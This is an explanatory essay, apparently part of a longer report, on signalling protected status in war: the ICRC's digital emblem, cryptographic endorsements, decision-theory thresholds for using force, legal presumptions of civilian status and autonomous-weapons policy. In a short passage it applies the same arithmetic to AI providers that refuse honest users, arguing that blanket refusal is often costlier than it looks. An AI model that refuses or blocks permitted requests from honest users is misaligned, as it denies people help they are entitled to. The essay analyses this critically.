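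Each check makes a false signal harder to pass off as genuine, but adds another way for a real hospital to fail the test. The weapon may have no connection to the database, or an enemy may jam the radar signal. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide unclear cases, but that wouldn't help if the weapon had lost contact with its operators.

One proposal for people on the move is the reverse of a surrender beacon. Manufacturers would put radio tags in all portable weapons, and an autonomous weapon would spare anyone without a tag. A wounded soldier separated from their rifle would then need no equipment to be safe. But every country would have to take part and add tags to the weapons it already has. Fighters would also have a reason to remove the tags, since the system would spare anyone carrying an untagged rifle.

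Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that a signal to stop weapons automatically could invite misuse. A human pilot might notice tanks parked outside a supposed hospital, but a drone that obeys the signal would turn away. Its operators might never learn that it had spared a target, so they couldn't investigate whether the signal was genuine.

### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The ICRC is developing an emblem for computer systems. Under the law of war, armies must respect and protect hospitals' digital systems as well as their buildings, but someone attacking a hospital's network can't see the red cross on its roof. *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* reports that nearly four years of consultations led the ICRC to choose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM).

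*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes how a digital emblem would work. A hospital uses a secret cryptographic key to sign a statement listing the network addresses of its protected systems and the statement's expiry date. An authority, such as a government or a humanitarian organisation, signs a second statement, called an endorsement, confirming that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. Before attacking a system, a military hacker fetches both statements, checks the signatures and decides whether to trust the authority. Changing the addresses in a copied emblem would invalidate its signature.

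The hacker must be able to check for an emblem without the hospital's computers noticing, whereas a warning at a checkpoint is useless unless the driver notices it. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, explain that attackers will heed emblems only if they are confident that targets can't fake them and that checking won't alert a target to an attack. If checking did alert targets, an army could put emblems on its own systems to warn it of attacks. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) presents a prototype and security proofs for tokens designed with this problem in mind.

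Letting attackers check for an emblem in secret makes it harder to hold them to account. A hospital might be able to prove that its emblem was available at the time of an attack, but it could not record who had looked at the emblem without ending that secrecy. An attacker can therefore claim not to have seen it, although Fainchtein and colleagues note that armed forces have a duty to check.

The ICRC presented a prototype, developed with the university ETH Zurich, in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026) reports that several national Red Cross societies have already tested it, but testing and refinement will take several more years. The emblem also needs technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, had planned a final round of comments on the requirements for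 November 2025, according to the history page of its *Digital Emblems (diem)* group. The requirements were still a working draft in June 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is due to produce a technical report on the emblem in January 2028, according to its *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

States would then have to write the emblem into the law of war, either by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. The ICRC is still gathering support. In November 2026 it presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, whose organisers had selected it as an outstanding case (ICRC, *The Digital Emblem*, 2026).

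Nobody knows yet how much the emblem will cost or whether attackers will respect it. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that some people might have had similar fears in 1864, when the red cross was new, but that marked ambulances turned out to be safer than unmarked ones. That is encouraging, but online attackers are often harder to identify than an army that shells an ambulance. Some states also attack humanitarian organisations because they oppose their work, according to Stéphane Duguin, who runs a foundation that defends such organisations. An emblem would help those states find their targets, so Fainchtein and colleagues require that a hospital be able to remove its emblem whenever the risk seems greater than the benefit.

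### What a certificate proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the hospital's key signed the emblem and that nobody has altered it since. In an endorsement, an authority states that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. Neither shows what the hospital's computers are doing. If an army secretly ran its targeting software on a marked server, every signature would still be valid. Linker's specification forbids using a marked address for unprotected services, but the cryptography can't enforce that rule. Anyone who stole the key could also sign false emblems until the hospital or the authority noticed.

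An authority may be dishonest too. If a government endorses its own army's medical service, its enemy has to decide whether to believe that government. Hinck and colleagues would prefer a central, neutral authority, and say the ICRC already plays this role for the physical emblem. But D'Cunha and Vignati say that no central body controls the physical emblem, and that the digital one must not have such a body either. They advise the ICRC on law and technology, so they are presumably right about its role. Their design lets each authorised user decide quickly when to display an emblem, but attackers have to work out which authorities to trust.

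*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes another decentralised system, Whiteflag, which records protective signs on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Recipients can verify who sent a message, and the message stays on record permanently, but they need other evidence to tell whether it is true.

Certificates can still discourage abuse, because an army that signs a false emblem leaves evidence of who did it. Hinck and colleagues point out that an authority could then revoke that emblem, or every emblem of the side that misused it. A heavier penalty can make honest signals easier to believe, as with the law against perfidy. But revoking all of a side's emblems would leave its genuine hospitals unmarked, though still legally protected.

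This kind of proof suits a hospital much better than a surrendering soldier. A hospital's protection depends largely on its status, which a health ministry can confirm in advance, but whether a surrender is genuine depends on what the soldier intends to do next. If an army gave each of its soldiers a beacon with an unforgeable certificate, an enemy drone could confirm that a signal came from a soldier in that army, but a soldier feigning surrender would pass the same check.

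## How should a person or a machine act when it cannot tell?

A sentry who has tried every warning may not know whether a driver is hostile, but must still decide what to do. One rule from decision theory is to compare the harms of the two possible mistakes, each weighted by its probability.

### A threshold for using force

Let *p* be the probability that a driver is hostile. A false alarm, here shooting a harmless driver, costs *F*. A miss, here letting an attacker through, costs *M*. If correct decisions cost nothing, shooting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Shooting is the cheaper option when

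$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If an attacker would kill ten people and a false alarm would kill one, the threshold for acting is a 1/11 probability of an attack, or about 9%. The army in the surrender game had the same threshold because it faced the same trade-off.

At the imaginary checkpoint, a driver who ignored the signal had only a 0.3% chance of being hostile. Shooting that driver is justified only if letting an attacker through is more than 330 times as bad as shooting an innocent driver, and very few car bombs have killed that many people. If the buried scale also registers a heavy load, the chance rises to 1.8% and the threshold falls to about 55 times as bad. A bomb in a crowded market could kill 55 people, so whether shooting is justified may depend on what lies beyond the checkpoint.

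Correct decisions can also have bad results. If shooting an attacker sets off the bomb and five of the ten people still die, the shot saves only five, and the threshold rises to 1/6.

Less harmful measures have much lower thresholds. A search might delay a harmless driver by ten minutes. If that delay is one ten-thousandth as bad as a death, and a search reliably stops the bomb, searching is worthwhile when the probability that the driver has a bomb is above about 0.001%. For an average driver the probability is 0.1%, well above that threshold, so the soldiers should search everyone if they have the time and can do it safely.

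Holding fire is a choice with an expected harm of *pM*, even though it may feel like doing nothing. An AI provider likewise harms honest users when it refuses their requests. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 people who wanted help with an attack tool were criminals. Refusing all 10,000 is better than helping all 10,000 only if helping a criminal does more than 99 times as much harm as refusing an honest person. Providers may well underestimate the harm of refusing, because a blocked user usually just leaves, while a serious misuse makes the news.

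### Declining to decide

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should abstain, meaning that it declines to classify a case. If every error costs the same, the system should abstain whenever its expected cost of error is higher than the cost of abstaining. The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. If abstaining costs *C*, it is the best choice when

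$$\frac{C}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{F}$$

With *F* = 1, *M* = 10 and *C* = 0.1, the sentry should abstain when the probability of hostility is between 1% and 90%. A driver who ignores the signal has a 0.3% probability of being hostile, so the sentry may let the car pass. If the car is also heavy, the probability is 1.8%, and the sentry should hold it for a closer look. The range shrinks as *C*, the penalty for abstaining, increases, and it disappears when *C* reaches 10/11.

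Any estimate of the harm from abstaining has to include the mistakes the sentry makes afterwards. If a delay reveals nothing new, the sentry faces the same choice a minute later and has lost time. Abstaining also requires a third option besides firing and holding fire, such as lowering a barrier. When a car is 20 metres away and still moving, a sentry who can't decide is in effect holding fire.

A machine might be able to wait longer than a person. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood reports that supporters of autonomous weapons argue that robots can gather more information before using deadly force because they don't need to protect themselves. If an attacker can destroy only a robot, and losing it is a tenth as bad as killing a harmless person, the threshold for shooting rises from 9% to 91%. This doesn't help if the robot is guarding people, because failing to shoot an attacker could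 get those people killed. An army could also let its robots fire as readily as its soldiers do.

### When nobody knows the base rate

These calculations require a probability of hostility, which depends on a base rate that the sentry may not know. Under the minimax rule, the sentry doesn't need the base rate and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected harm is lowest. A policy with false-alarm rate *α* and miss rate *β* has an expected harm per driver of *αF* on a road where everyone is harmless, *βM* where everyone is hostile, and something between the two on any other road. At this checkpoint, the best policy under this rule makes *αF* and *βM* equal.

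With the same losses as before, the minimax sentry shoots every driver who slows down or keeps going, and 82% of those who stop. That means shooting 88% of harmless drivers and failing to shoot 9% of hostile ones. If 1 driver in 1,000 is hostile, the expected loss is almost 90 times that of never shooting anyone, because the policy is suited to a road where about 1 driver in 8 is hostile.

The rule leads to more sensible decisions if the soldiers know an upper limit on the base rate. Shooting drivers who ignore the signal prevents more harm than it causes only if more than 1 driver in 31 is hostile. Soldiers who are sure that the share is lower should hold their fire, whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But the selective records described earlier are too incomplete for them to be sure.

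### May soldiers trade one person's risk for another's?

If a miss is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the expected-cost rule the sentry should shoot every driver who ignores the signal. Out of 100,000 drivers, this policy would kill 9,990 harmless people and stop 30 attackers, who would have killed 12,000. The arithmetic is correct, but many people would consider the policy monstrous.

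Someone who judges actions by their consequences can reply that the 12,000 are innocent too. But on a rights-based view, the harmless drivers have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and saving other people doesn't compensate them. Killing someone by mistake is also different from failing to stop a killer. Force would therefore be justified only if there were strong evidence about the particular driver, no gentler option was available, and it was expected to save more lives than it took.

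Rights-based views still need a threshold, because evidence is never certain. If a sentry shoots people who each have a 95% probability of being hostile, he will kill, on average, one harmless person for every 19 attackers. But a rights-based threshold wouldn't keep falling as the possible harm grew. It might be lower for a driver who knowingly took a risk by ignoring a clear warning, but the sentry usually can't tell whether a driver understood the warning.

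People also disagree about how much weight soldiers may give to their own lives. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that, in fighting terrorism, a state's duty to protect its soldiers comes before its duty to bystanders outside its control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take as much care with foreign civilians as they would with their own. The second view seems more convincing at a checkpoint, because the army chose where to put it and how to protect it, while the drivers may have no other road. The soldiers also have a personal interest in a low threshold for opening fire, and the drivers have no say in setting it.

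### How the law treats doubt

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt (Article 50), but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

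Slight doubt is not enough to protect someone, because soldiers could then hardly ever attack. The ICRC's 2026 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes the test as whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". The presumption therefore mainly means that the attacker needs evidence to treat a person as a target, and the person doesn't have to prove anything.

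Intent can still determine whether soldiers may attack someone. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. Soldiers may attack the thief as a fighter if the weapons are for the enemy, but not if the thief wants to sell them for personal gain, because that isn't direct participation in hostilities. A guard who sees someone carrying rifles out through a fence can't tell which motive the thief has.

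The presumptions may also protect drivers at a checkpoint less than they seem to. Soldiers there often justify firing as self-defence, and Gaston points out that the law of war doesn't address self-defence.

The United States, which hasn't joined the Protocol, long rejected the presumption. Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* quotes the 2016 edition of the military's Law of War Manual as saying that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes that the Department of Defense considered such a presumption neither legally required nor operationally advisable. The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023, and the new text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

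The update also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. But the Department of Defense still referred in its announcement to "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time", which leaves room for honest mistakes. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War*, considers the changes significant but confusing to implement.

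It is unclear whether the 2023 wording still stands, and the Pentagon has since cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that it also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and the reaction may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the program. This doesn't prove that the cuts caused the deaths, but a presumption is of little use if nobody has the time or the records to check a target.

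### Does a presumption reward mimicry?

The earlier US manual objected that a presumption could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military targets apart from civilians. The objection has some merit, because if soldiers must hold their fire when in doubt, an enemy has a reason to create doubt, for example by fighting in civilian clothes. In the surrender game, an army that honoured every surrender attracted every potential impostor.

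But dropping the presumption to deter mimicry would put many harmless people in danger. Suppose a town has 990 harmless people and 10 fighters, all in civilian clothes, and an army attacks half of the uniformed fighters it sees. To remove the advantage of taking off a uniform, the army would have to attack half of everyone in civilian clothes, or 495 harmless people and 5 fighters. The harmless people can't avoid this by changing their behaviour, since the fighters are copying them. Punishing perfidy, by contrast, targets the impostors. The presumption also stops protecting fighters once there is enough evidence against them, although some soldiers may die before there is.

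### Rules that don't depend on intent

An army can avoid judging intent by responding only to hostile acts. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, Wood recommends something close to this for wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms. Soldiers and machines would treat people of doubtful status as civilians until they took a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. Someone who directs mortar fire by phone also takes part, but a cautious rule would spare that person until there was conclusive evidence of their role.

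Waiting for a hostile act lets the enemy strike first. That may be acceptable if the first shot would hit an armoured vehicle, but it is no defence against a suicide bomber, whose first hostile act is the explosion. AI providers can adopt a similar rule and judge a request by its content instead of the user's aims, as Linder, Segal and colleagues propose for cybersecurity. Because this rule treats criminals and honest users alike, the provider still has to decide how much help to criminals it will accept in order to serve honest users.

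Another approach limits what a machine may attack. John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in 2006 that autonomous weapons should target other machines and weapons, and that humans should decide whether to target people. If the target is an unmanned drone, there is nobody aboard who might be surrendering, and a mistake usually destroys only property. But a weapon that attacks a tank will probably kill the crew, who may have been about to surrender, and one that destroys a rifle may kill whoever is holding it.

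The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars, warships and tanks. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, use or purpose, and their status can change quickly. A truck may carry soldiers in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon. To decide that an object is military by purpose, an attacker has to work out what the enemy intends to do with it, so hidden intent can be a problem even when the target isn't a person. The limit wouldn't prevent every mistake. Wood acknowledges that an anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles.

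Commanders can also confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The ICRC reports that militaries already do this with most of them, sometimes using barriers to keep people out. This raises the base rate of fighters among the people present. In an area with 1,000 enemy fighters and 10 civilians, a randomly chosen person has a 99% chance of being a fighter. If 200 more civilians come back to fetch their belongings, that chance falls to 83%, but the weapon's instructions stay the same. Even an area without civilians may contain wounded or surrendering soldiers.

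### When does it help to ask a human?

Many proposals have the machine refer doubtful cases to a person. Human Rights Watch argues that people can gauge intention from subtle clues, such as tone of voice and facial expressions, because they can identify with other people. But in the experiments described earlier, people judging strangers did only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. An operator watching silent, grainy drone video also lacks some of those clues, including tone of voice.

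A person can improve the decision by bringing evidence that the machine lacks. A soldier who recognises the driver as the local baker has such evidence, while an operator who sees the same images and the machine's classification may have none. A machine close to the fighting may even have better information than the person supervising it from a distance.

Human review also takes time. If the checkpoint's computer referred all 10,020 drivers who ignored the signal to a reviewer, five minutes per case would add up to 835 hours. At five seconds per case, the work would take about 14 hours, but the reviewer would probably approve most of the computer's recommendations without much thought. The ICRC warns that some weapons could attack too fast for anyone to intervene.

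Referring a decision to a person who adds no information may still be justified, because a person can take responsibility for it. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. However, responsibility changes how people weigh mistakes without making them better at telling who is hostile. A sentry who fears a trial for killing a civilian will hold fire more often, and one who fears blame for a bombing will shoot sooner. Holding a reviewer responsible is also unfair if they have no real chance to disagree with the machine.

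Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that Wood examines in work on high-stakes uses of AI. If this means that a person must approve each strike, it amounts to a ban on these weapons, which by definition attack without further human input. Some existing systems probably meet the demand if it means that a person sets strict limits in advance and can call the weapon back.

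### Should weapons that target people be banned?

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. Its main argument is that whoever activates such a weapon doesn't know whom it will strike, or exactly when and where, and so has to make sure beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful. This may be feasible for warships, whose status rarely changes, but a soldier can become protected within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. The ICRC thinks a large swarm of weapons that couldn't recognise this might leave no survivors, which could break the ban on denying quarter.

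*Targeting people* (2019), by the disarmament group Article 36, explains that these weapons detect people through "proxy indicators" such as contours and gestures. The ICRC adds that a machine's sensors could register similar movements when someone lays down a rifle and when someone gets ready to shoulder it. It concludes that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender. The record of human judgement makes that conclusion doubtful, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

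The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, and limiting where, for how long and on what scale armies may use the rest. It cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which came after most states found weaker restrictions inadequate, and the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used them in war. It says a ban on targeting people would fit present practice, in which autonomous weapons attack objects. The reported killings at Chasiv Yar suggest that this practice may already be changing. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

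Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law mainly regulates attacks, so a weapon that is unlawful in one place may be lawful in another. In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre in a city contains many soldiers and five to ten civilians, and a busy office building stands next door. The command centre's importance would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers, but also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

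Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that Article 57 would require the attacker to choose the drone because it kills fewer civilians. One objection is that the drone would aim at the cleaner holding the mop, whereas the bomb would kill the cleaner incidentally. Wood answers that only the commander can target anyone in the legal sense, because the drone isn't an agent, and that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases.

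This is a good argument against the claim that autonomous weapons always make war worse for civilians, but it holds only if the drone's error rate is known and the bomb is the only alternative. The ICRC draws the opposite lesson from the same article, though both can be right in different attacks. It says attackers may have to avoid an autonomous weapon if they could feasibly use a different weapon that lets a person intervene and so reduces harm to civilians.

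The case for a ban therefore has to rest on how armies would use these weapons overall. A ban would rule out some attacks like Wood's, in which a drone would spare civilians. Without a ban, each decision would be left to commanders who have reasons to be optimistic about their own weapons and whose mistakes may leave no witnesses. The danger of leaving it to them seems much smaller for a drone confined to one building for a few minutes than for weapons that hunt people over a wide area.

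### The November 2026 conference

States discussed these questions in Geneva in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. On 21 November they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST says the 98 either support one or are open to negotiating one.

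The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The experts may produce a useful text, but Løvold warns that opponents could try again to delay when states decide whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.
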